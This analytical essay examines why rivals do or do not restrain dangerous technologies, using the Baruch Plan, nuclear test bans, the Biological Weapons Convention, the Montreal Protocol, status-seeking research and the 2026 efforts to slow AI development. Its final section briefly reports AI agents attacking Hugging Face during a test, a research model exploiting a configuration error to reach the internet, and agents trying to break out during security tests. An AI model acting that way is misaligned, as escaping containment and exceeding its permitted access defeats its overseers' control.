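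Distrust is enough to explain why Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, but a fairer plan might also have failed. Even after the United States had given up its last bomb, its scientists would still have known how to build another, while Baruch thought a country starting from scratch might need several years. The plan would therefore have made the Soviet lag permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a deal might have been possible if circumstances had been very different, for example if the Soviets had been willing to accept junior status. But a government may refuse junior status out of pride or because it fears what the senior partner will do, and the Soviet record is not enough to tell which motive applied.

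Baruch's vanity probably made the terms worse. He had inherited a milder plan from a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, but he refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for it. He added a demand to abolish the veto over punishment, which Acheson and others considered pointless because other states could respond to a serious violation anyway, if necessary by war. Zaidi and Dafoe think the negotiations would have failed even with a humbler negotiator, because there were so many other obstacles.

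Leaders on both sides were also less afraid of an arms race than they should have been. Stalin does not seem to have feared one much. Many American officials expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too crude to catch up soon. In terms of the two-developer example, neither government acted as though *C*, the further loss from ruin, was large.

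### The Partial Test Ban

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave the United States and the Soviet Union a much clearer idea of what they could lose. In August 1963, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty came into force on 10 October, according to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963). Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing state's borders.

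The three governments had begun negotiating a complete ban in 1958, but could not agree on how to check underground tests. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters debris that other countries can collect, whereas a small one underground can look like an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept only two or three. The treaty avoided the dispute by banning only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It needed no inspectors, so it did not expose Soviet secrets as the Baruch Plan would have.

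Fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably helped bring about the 1963 test ban treaty, because before the crisis Khrushchev had rejected a ban on atmospheric tests from Eisenhower in 1959 and similar offers from Kennedy in 1961 and 1962. But the Soviet Union had also just finished two large series of tests, and it was quarrelling with China, whose bomb programme it no longer wanted to help. The timing therefore fits the idea that danger brings rivals together, but doesn't prove it.

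The signatories gave up little. *Good news* (Lendon, 2026) reports 2,055 nuclear tests since 1945, and roughly three quarters of them took place after the treaty was signed. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which harmed everyone, but it did not stop the superpowers from developing new warheads.

It also left them ahead of everyone else. Underground testing is harder and more expensive than testing in the open air, which matters more to a country just starting. China denounced the treaty as a fraud and tested its first bomb the following year. France also refused to sign and continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974. Two leading states that care about rank may willingly accept a limit that hinders their challengers, so Washington and Moscow signing the treaty is not good evidence that they had put rivalry aside.

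### How the nuclear limits ended

From 1972, the superpowers agreed on a series of limits on their nuclear weapons. The last was New START, signed in 2010, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

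Verification had already broken down by then. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, saying it could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine, but it promised to keep to the limits on warheads. Russia had accepted the same inspections when the two sides were less hostile.

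Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that Donald Trump ignored the offer and insisted that a new treaty include China. An American official, Thomas DiNanno, argued in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate. He cited China's unconstrained build-up and Russia's short-range weapons. Russia replied that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

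China has refused to join nuclear arms limits, saying that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It has more than 600 warheads, and they have about 4,000 each. An equal limit of 1,550 would not have forced China to scrap any, but inspections could have shown an enemy where to find them, which is more dangerous for a country with fewer weapons. A limit close to China's present number would have kept it in third place. Either fear of attack or concern for rank could therefore explain the refusal. The case also shows a limit of Snidal's argument that concern about relative gains matters less when there are more competitors. Two roughly equal rivals could agree on the same number, but a third that is smaller and growing has made it harder to find terms that all three will accept.

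Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They announced no talks on arms control, and Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that New START has no agreed successor. All three evidently find it easy to agree that they share the danger, but they still disagree about what each should give up.

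Restraint on testing has lasted longer, even though the treaty behind it has never come into force. States adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, in 1996. To take effect, it needs ratification by 44 named countries, and it still lacks ratification from nine of them, including the United States, Russia and China. Yet countries have carried out fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 in the five decades before that, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). North Korea carried out the most recent test in September 2017, and in January 2026 the period without tests became the longest since 1945.

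Restraint in nuclear testing looks like an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and it may be about to break down. In October 2025, Trump said the United States would test "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, and Putin then ordered preparations for Russian tests. Neither claimed to want tests regardless of what the other did. In February 2026, an American official, Christopher Yeaw, accused China of a secret low-yield nuclear explosion in June 2020. He said the United States would not remain at a disadvantage (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). China called the charge a lie. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no conclusive evidence of a test.

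The treaty's monitors had found no such test, but they can detect only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT. Monitoring has improved greatly since 1963, and the dispute is now about explosions still too small to detect. A test that small would add little to a rival's power, but suspicion of one can still give a government a reason, or an excuse, to end its own restraint.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

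The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins except in types and quantities they could justify for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. They also had to destroy any existing weapons within nine months.

The United States had little desire for biological weapons when President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would also have been more useful to poorer states than to the United States. The United States could therefore renounce biological weapons and still want to stay ahead of its rivals.

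The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. Inspection would also be difficult, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines needs much the same equipment as one that grows them for weapons. Other countries can't check such a factory from a distance in the way they can detect atmospheric nuclear tests, by sampling the air for fallout.

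The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The programme worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases.

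In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory but could not prove it at the time. Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the matter in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) by showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. The Soviet Union had cheated for well over a decade before Vladimir Pasechnik, a leading Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and gave its rivals a detailed account. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the biological weapons programme in 1992.

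A secret weapon can't impress or deter other countries, so neither prestige abroad nor deterrence explains the Soviet biological weapons programme well. Fear of falling behind a secret American programme is a more plausible motive. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were still making biological weapons until he visited their former facilities in 1991. His memoir is one man's account, and he had a reason to justify his work. Military ambition and bureaucratic interest probably also kept the programme going. But if he described his colleagues' attitude accurately, some of them were racing against a programme that no longer existed, and they could have learned this from inspections of American sites.

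Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of biological defence programmes and drug companies. The Soviet Union had made a similar objection in 1946. But the United States had given up its own biological weapons, so states can apparently object to inspections on these grounds whether or not they intend to cheat.

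### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. World production of the main CFCs fell for several years, then rose again in the 1980s as other uses grew. In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring.

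In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon decided to stop altogether by 1996, and developing countries agreed to do so by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol. Production of the ozone-destroying substances it originally controlled has fallen by about 99 per cent.

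Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did so. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) draws on 1988 estimates from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Acting alone would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If other countries also carried out the Montreal Protocol, the benefits to the United States would rise to about $3.6 trillion. These figures depend on assumptions about deaths over several generations, but the true cost would have to be dozens of times higher than estimated to change the conclusion.

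Rivalry could hardly have made a difference here. Even if a rival had gained as much from the American cuts as the Americans did, without paying anything, the United States would have refused to act only at a rivalry weight *w* above about 0.98. Uncertainty about how much damage the ozone layer could take also mattered little, because each reduction was worth far more than it cost.

Poorer countries had different incentives. China and India expected hundreds of millions of people to buy refrigerators, and CFCs were the cheapest way to cool them. If those countries had stayed outside the Montreal Protocol, their CFC production could eventually have offset much of the members' reductions.

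Barrett argues that the protocol solved this problem by changing countries' incentives. Members could not buy CFCs, or many products that contained them, from countries outside the agreement, and from 1993 they could not sell CFCs to those countries either. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Ten identical countries each decide whether to cut CFCs. Cutting costs a country 5 and gives all ten countries, including itself, a benefit of 3 each. Without trade limits, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Cutting leaves a country 2 worse off than not cutting, whatever the others do, so no country cuts, even though each would gain 25 if all ten did.

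Now suppose each member loses 1 in trade for every country outside the agreement, and each outsider loses 1 for every member. The table shows a country's total payoff.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 13 | 12 |
| 9 | 25 | 18 |

The Montreal Protocol's trade limits turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a country does best by joining once six others have joined. Everyone joining is a stable outcome, but so is everyone refusing. The first countries to join could therefore lose heavily if nobody followed. The protocol reduced this risk by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it.

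The trade limits also work on countries that care about rank. Without them, if nine countries join and one stays out, the outsider gets 27 and each member gets 22, so refusing puts it ahead. With them, the outsider gets 18 and each member gets 21. Even a country that cares only about rank (*w* = 1) would therefore rather join and tie with the other members than stay out and fall behind. Shared danger alone cannot get such a country to join, but a penalty can if it hurts the outsider more than the members.

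A penalty is useful only if others expect members to impose it. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's trade limits were credible because they also protected the members. Without them, producers could have moved their factories to countries outside the protocol and sold CFCs back to the members, who would have paid for the cuts and got little in return.

In 1990, members also created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals, and it has since provided more than $4 billion. If such a fund pays 3 units of the model's 5-unit cost of cutting, a country will join once five others have, instead of six. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had demanded financial help. The fund's effect is hard to separate from that of the threat to trade, because both arrived within a few years of each other and almost no country stayed out long enough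 to suffer the full penalty.

The protocol later survived a serious case of cheating. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that CFC-11 emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher after 2012 than before, although countries were reporting almost no production. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase, or somewhat more, to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam manufacturers who openly said they used the banned chemical.

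The Chinese government inspected factories, closed illegal producers and prosecuted some offenders. Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported in 2021 that emissions from eastern China had returned by 2019 to about their level before the increase. The firms had apparently cheated because the banned chemical was cheaper, and the government had little reason to defend them. Persuading a government to close its own secret programme would have been much harder.

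About five years passed between the start of the increase and the publication of a report on it. That delay was tolerable because the ozone layer responds slowly, but a technology race might be over in that time.

### Comparing the cases

| | Baruch Plan (1946) | Partial Test Ban (1963) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Montreal Protocol (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How widely was the danger shared? | Very widely, but leaders discounted it | Fallout reached everyone | Epidemics could spread, but an attacker might hope to escape | Everyone, though skin cancer threatened some populations more |
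| What advantage did states give up? | An American monopoly and a Soviet chance to match it | Tests in the open air | For the US, a weapon it valued little | Cheap chemicals and some markets |
| Could others see cheating? | Only with intrusive inspectors | Yes, from outside the country | Rarely | Yes, but slowly |
| What did keeping the agreement cost? | Potentially a great deal | Little | Little for the US | Little compared with the benefits |
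| Was rank at stake? | Yes | Yes, but the leaders kept their places | Not much | Hardly at all |
| What happened? | No agreement | The signatories kept it but tested underground | The Soviet Union cheated in secret | CFCs almost disappeared |

The Biological Weapons Convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, even though it required little sacrifice and put little prestige at stake. A small sacrifice seems not to be enough when nobody can detect cheating. The test ban and the Montreal Protocol also required little sacrifice, but outsiders could detect violations, so we can't tell from them whether the small sacrifice or the ability to detect violations mattered more.

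None of the four combines a large sacrifice with good verification, and a limit on a decisive technology would need both. The closest historical example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each let the other's inspectors watch. By 1991, they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet, more than twice the American number. A government that cared mainly about relative losses would hardly have accepted that. But Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to end the rivalry, and both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

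### Are the successes only the easy cases?

People who write about cooperation tend to choose cases in which states signed an agreement. When rivals fail to agree, there is often no treaty to study, so the failure is easier to forget. In October 1949, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed that the United States invite other nations to join it in pledging not to develop the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, without first raising the idea with Moscow, Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue. A list of treaties would omit this episode, although the hydrogen bomb was more powerful than any weapon the superpowers later gave up.

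Selection can also happen before anyone writes a history, when governments decide which treaties to sign. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states often keep their agreements because they sign only those that require little of them. A high rate of compliance may therefore reflect governments' choice of treaties more than the treaties' power to change what governments do.

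These four cases include failures, but they were all picked because they were well known, so they still cannot show how often rivals cooperate. They can show how particular obstacles work and whether an agreement changed what a state was going to do.

By that standard, the selection objection does not apply to the Montreal Protocol. CFC production was rising before it, China and India joined only after their incentives changed, and later cheating in China tested the protocol. But the objection that ozone was an easy case does apply. Hardly any power or prestige depended on CFCs, and some of the largest manufacturers, such as DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. The protocol is therefore poor evidence about whether states will give up a lead, though it is still good evidence about how to design an agreement.

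The Partial Test Ban is valuable evidence because it shows that two enemies could keep an agreement about nuclear weapons, which were central to their rivalry and, for some states, a source of prestige. Yet the superpowers mostly moved their tests underground, as Downs and his colleagues would have expected. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a case of mutual restraint, because only one superpower held back, and it had decided to do so before the treaty existed.

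The long pause in nuclear testing is stronger evidence that rivals can hold back together than the 1963 treaty is. The rate fell from about 40 tests a year to fewer than one every two years. The United States had already carried out 1,030 tests and could increasingly rely on computer simulation, so stopping preserved its lead. Russia's economy was in crisis when its pause began. China had carried out only 45 tests, so a permanent end to testing would leave it with far less data than either rival. It still signed the comprehensive ban in 1996, and no one has proved that it has tested since.

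China hurried to finish a last series of tests before it signed, so it had probably learned enough for the arsenal it then wanted. It therefore gave up less by stopping than one would infer from the numbers. Still, China stopped testing the most prestigious of weapons while it was behind, and it has held back for three decades without a treaty in force.

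## Can the wish for status be made to favour restraint?

The agreements that worked changed what people could gain by acting on their wish for rank, without changing the wish itself. Frank's common safety limits would do the same. Two other proposals go further. One would change what earns status, so that a firm or government could gain it by holding back. The other would change people, so that they care more about others and less about beating them.

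### Contests that spare bystanders

In *Efficient Status Seeking*, the economist Roger Congleton (1989) studied contests in which a person's satisfaction depends on how much they spend on status compared with others. Competitors tend to spend too much, because raising one person's status lowers someone else's. But many of these contests also benefit people outside them, and Congleton thought such contests would probably displace more wasteful ones.

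*Some status games are worth playing*, Henderson's newsletter essay on Congleton's paper, gives examples of how status contests affect other people. When two climbers compete for the highest peaks, nobody else gains much, whereas scientists who compete for prestige produce knowledge that others can use. Duels and street races hurt people, so societies have suppressed them. Competitors may also prefer contests that offer something besides rank, such as charity balls, and prizes or medals can encourage them to choose these.

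A society can suppress duels because it has courts and police, but no such authority stands above states. Societies could also watch many duels before banning them, but they could not try again after a race that ended in ruin. A contest that involves everyone is also hard to leave. Henderson gives the example of a person who refuses to "dress for success" and loses status and income while others carry on.

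Rivals can also add a safer contest without giving up the dangerous one. The Moon race gave the superpowers something to win other than a war and put only a few volunteers at risk, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew throughout the 1960s. If fear was driving the arms race, a new way to win prestige could not have stopped it.

Economists also disagree about who should steer such contests. Jaeger (2004), in *Status Seeking and Social Welfare*, identified ways to use status rewards to encourage acts that benefit others and discourage harmful ones. *Polycentric status contests* (2026) presents a model in which markets tend to break up the worst contests into competing hierarchies, while governments often support a single hierarchy. This gives reason to doubt that governments would deliberately make a national technology race less prestigious.

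### Honour for taking less

Experiments show that people give status to those who hold back. In *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas*, Hardy and Van Vugt (2006) gave 150 students, in groups of three, a common pool of 500 pence per group. Each student could take any amount, but if the three together took more than 500, nobody got anything. The students then saw what each had taken and rated one another on a seven-point scale.

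| Member of the group | Average status rating | Average preference as a future partner |
|---|---|---|
| Took least | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Took a middling amount | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Took most | 3.9 | 3.2 |

Those who took least earned less, an average of 147 pence compared with 208 for the others. In a second round, the average amount taken fell from 142 pence to 126. Hardy and Van Vugt attribute the fall to students knowing that others could see their choices. But every group played in public, so there was no private group for comparison, and groups that had overdrawn the pool had another reason to take less.

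Another of their experiments compared public with private giving. Sixty-six younger students each divided 100 pence between themselves and a group fund, and only half of the groups saw what each member had given. In those groups, contributions rose to 68 pence in the second round, compared with 57 in the private groups. Their members chose the most generous person as leader 82 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent in the private groups, which is about what one would expect by chance. The published version, Hardy and Van Vugt's *Nice guys finish first* (2006), adds that people gained more status when their generosity cost them more.

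In *A Status Theory of Collective Action* (2009), the sociologist Robb Willer argues that people honour a contribution because it shows that the contributor cares about the group. He tested this in four experiments. In the first, people who contributed more to a joint effort gained status and influence, and others cooperated with them more and gave them more valuable gifts. The next two replicated these findings. Outside observers honoured contributors too, and a contribution earned more respect when it was a larger share of what the person had. In the fourth, Willer told some contributors that their group respected them highly, and they then contributed more and felt closer to the group.

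The fourth experiment is the best evidence that respect itself motivates people, because in many other experiments a good reputation also earns people money. In *Stabilizing the Earth's climate is not a losing game* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2006), for example, groups of six students paid into a climate fund, which the researchers doubled and spent on a newspaper advertisement about protecting the climate. Between payments, the students decided whether to give money to one another. They paid substantially more into the fund when others could see their payments under a pseudonym than when they paid anonymously. They also gave more to students who had paid into the fund, so contributors could recover some of their money.

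*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes a similar game in which players kept up their contributions to a common fund for 16 rounds. Contributions collapsed when the players learned that nobody would have another chance to reward them for a good reputation. A laboratory that holds back to please customers or regulators might likewise stop holding back once it is so close to winning that it no longer needs their approval.

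### Who sees, and what they admire

Restraint earns little honour when the work is secret. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, after hearing that Germany had given up its bomb project. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for his later work against nuclear weapons, but his departure could not make restraint look admirable to the other scientists in 1944 because he had kept his reason from them.

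A state can keep a project secret and still expect glory from it, as the Soviet Union did with its Moon programme. But if the Soviets had quietly decided to slow down for safety, nobody abroad would have known. Offering prestige for restraint is unlikely to help when a government means to hide a weapon permanently, because it isn't seeking prestige abroad from that weapon. Inspectors could make restraint visible in both cases, but only if the government lets them in.

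The audience must also admire restraint, and rivalry between groups makes this less likely. Kellogg Insight's *Nice Guys Finish Last* (2011) describes three experiments by Nir Halevy, Robert Livingston and colleagues. Participants in groups of four each had chips worth $20, which they could keep or contribute. Depending on the experiment, a contribution could help only their own group, help another group as well, or help their own at the other's expense. They then rated one another's prestige, which people grant freely, and dominance, which rests on fear.

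Participants who kept everything had less prestige than contributors but more dominance. Those who helped both groups ranked lowest on both measures. When participants chose a leader for a contest between groups, they preferred dominant people and were least likely to choose benevolent ones. A government that limits a dangerous technology protects its rival's citizens as well as its own, so its public may judge it much as participants judged those who helped both groups. The government might do better to present the limit as protection for its own people.

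However, what people admire can change. Scott Sagan argued that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty changed how nuclear weapons affected a state's prestige. In the early 1960s, a state could gain standing by acquiring them, but by the 1990s Ukraine could gain it by giving up the weapons on its territory and joining the treaty as a non-nuclear state. Ukraine also received money, reactor fuel and security assurances, and it did not control the launch codes, so prestige was at most one of its reasons for disarming. Still, the case suggests that a treaty can change what earns respect as well as what is legal.

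### How much honour would be enough?

The worked example with two developers shows roughly how large the reward must be. With a rivalry weight *w* of 0.5 and no further loss from ruin, a developer facing a restrained rival gets a utility of 3 from restraint and 3.9 from racing. If the rival races, the developer gets −0.6 from restraint and 1 from racing. Suppose that when only one developer races, it loses honour worth *S* and the other gains the same amount. If both make the same choice, neither gains nor loses honour.

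| Value of honour (*S*) | Result at *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | Racing is better whatever the rival does |
| From 0.9 to 1.6 | Each does best by matching the other |
| Above 1.6 | Restraint is better whatever the rival does |

Honour can therefore encourage restraint even though status is relative. Two developers who both hold back have equal status, and each keeps holding back to avoid being the only one in disgrace. But at *w* = 1, *S* must exceed 3, the entire expected lead. Honour for restraint also has to compete with any honour the winner receives. A developer who expects the public to celebrate the first success and forget how it was achieved will give less weight to the disgrace of racing.

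### Safety as a contest in appearances

Audiences reward what they can see, and a competitor can try to look careful without being careful. The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention while preparing to break it. Even without outright deceit, a laboratory that wants praise may put its effort into the precautions that attract attention.

Praise is more useful for careless laboratories than for conscientious ones. Suppose a laboratory can spend up to ten weeks on safety. Each week of public tests cuts the risk of an accident by 1 percentage point, and each week of internal security, which outsiders never see, cuts it by 2. A laboratory that competes for praise spends all ten weeks on tests and cuts the risk by 10 points. If it would otherwise have spent three weeks on security, cutting the risk by 6 points, the contest has made everyone safer. If it would have spent seven,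 cutting the risk by 14 points, the contest has done harm.

Evidence of a real sacrifice is harder to fake than a promise. In Willer's theory, a contribution earns respect only if it seems both to help the group and to require a sacrifice from the giver, so halting a project should earn much more respect than publishing a promise. But outsiders can judge the sacrifice only if they know what the project was worth, because a firm might stop work that was failing anyway and claim credit for caution.

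Visible virtue can also annoy competitors. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a paper on the social costs of helping others, points out that a good reputation is a positional good, so people who look worse by comparison may respond competitively. *Hidden altruism in a real-world setting* (Raihani, 2014) found that donors on a fundraising website were more likely to hide their names when they gave very small or very large amounts. The most generous may have wanted to avoid resentment. Similarly, a laboratory that advertises that it is more cautious than its rivals may provoke them to attack its motives instead of copying its precautions.

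### Changing people instead

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Persson and Savulescu propose altering human motives. They start from the claim that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools. In their view, people care most about family, friends and the near future, feel hardly more for a million victims than for a few, and feel less responsible for harm that they merely allow or that they cause together with many others.

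Persson and Savulescu add that it is much easier to do harm than good. Most drivers could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many lives at once. Advancing technology magnifies this difference, because smaller groups can kill more people and billions of ordinary lives can together damage the climate. They conclude that moral education is too slow on its own, and that scientists should also look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They call this moral enhancement and acknowledge that the research has barely begun.

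In the worked example, two developers who are indifferent to each other, rather than rivalrous, need only a little trust to settle on restraint. Mild goodwill would make their agreement more secure. If each valued the other's gains at a tenth of their own (*w* = −0.1), restraint would be worth 6.6 and racing 4.98 if the other held back. If the other raced, restraint would be worth 2.28 and racing 2.2. Each would then hold back whatever the other did, even without any further loss from ruin.

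However, the treatment would have to reach almost everyone who might lead a project. In the earlier example of five developers, halving the share of competitors in the population from 12 to 6 per cent would cut the chance that at least one developer is a competitor only from 47 to about 27 per cent. To bring the chance below 5 per cent, the share would have to fall to about 1 per cent. A government might also fear that treating its own people would make them easy victims if its rivals did not do the same, in which case enhancement would need the same kind of agreement as disarmament.

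Making people more altruistic might also produce the wrong kind of altruism. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (2010) gave men oxytocin, a hormone that Persson and Savulescu discuss as a possible enhancer. The men became more generous towards their own group and more willing to attack another group in defence, but no more willing to do so for gain. Since people in the button experiments attacked mainly out of fear, a drug with this effect could make a race more likely.

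### Freedom and institutions

The bioethicist John Harris objects that moral enhancement could take away people's freedom to do wrong. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), he draws on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God creates human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that there would be no virtue in doing right if a treatment made wrongdoing impossible. He also thinks feelings are a poor guide without reasoning, because a strong aversion may be either a prejudice or a proper response to cruelty. He would rather improve people's understanding through education and better thinking.

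Persson and Savulescu reply that a kind person who is never tempted to torture anyone is no less free than a cruel one, and that an enhanced person would act for the same reasons as people who are already good. This seems right for a treatment that makes people somewhat more sympathetic. But they go further in an article about an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that changes people's intentions whenever they are about to commit a grave crime. They accept that it would take away some freedom and argue that preventing the crimes could be worth the loss.

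The objection is stronger if enhancement is compulsory. In a 2008 article, Persson and Savulescu suggested that safe and effective moral enhancement should be obligatory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. But somebody would have to decide which motives to strengthen, and somebody would have to enforce the treatment. Persson and Savulescu note that the people using these techniques would be the same flawed people who need them. A ruler could call obedience a moral improvement, and this danger remains even if Persson and Savulescu are right about free will.

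Another objection is that institutions have already produced a great deal of cooperation among people with ordinary motives. The Montreal Protocol, for example, did not require anyone to become kinder. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue more broadly in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that people extend moral concern to outsiders when conditions are favourable, without any change in their biology, as the abolition of slavery shows.

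Persson and Savulescu answer that moral progress has been far slower than technical progress, and that good institutions depend on people willing to support them. Voters may remove a government that asks them to make large sacrifices for foreigners or future generations. The historical cases don't refute this reply, because the most successful agreements required little sacrifice.

The reply is more convincing about climate change than about a race that could destroy the countries taking part. A rich voter may escape most of the damage from her own emissions, so altruism matters a great deal. But a government that expects a race to destroy its own country would want to stop even if it cared nothing for foreigners. Better evidence of the danger could persuade even a competitive government within months, whereas no treatment yet exists that would change its leaders' motives.

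## What have the attempts to slow AI development shown?

The attempt to slow AI development is only a few months old. It shows how rivals behave when they say they are moving too fast, but nobody knows yet whether they will hold back for long.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. They warned that once AI can do AI research, capabilities may improve faster than anyone can understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not ask for the slowdown to begin immediately.

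The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Like the hockey players who voted for helmets, they wanted a common rule while competing without one. But signing required little of them, so the companies' later actions are better evidence.

### What stopped and what carried on

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. In July, a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then suspended part of its training while it improved security, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security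 overhaul* (2026).

Between the two pauses, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff at a meeting that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Altman promised to admit evaluators too.

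On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if safety work fell short. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic is moving more than a hundred employees to safety and related work, but has not halted smaller-scale research.

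| Measure | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller-scale training and evaluation |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Security work, including tests in which AI agents tried to break out |
| Anthropic, November to January or later | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models |
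| Anthropic, for 14 days after it trains a frontier model | Use of that model to make future models more capable | Use of that model for safety, alignment and security work |

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that worked at double speed for 46 weeks and stopped for six would still make about 77 per cent more progress in a year than it used to.

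### Could a rival have checked?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see it begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the company had just reached a natural gap between training runs.

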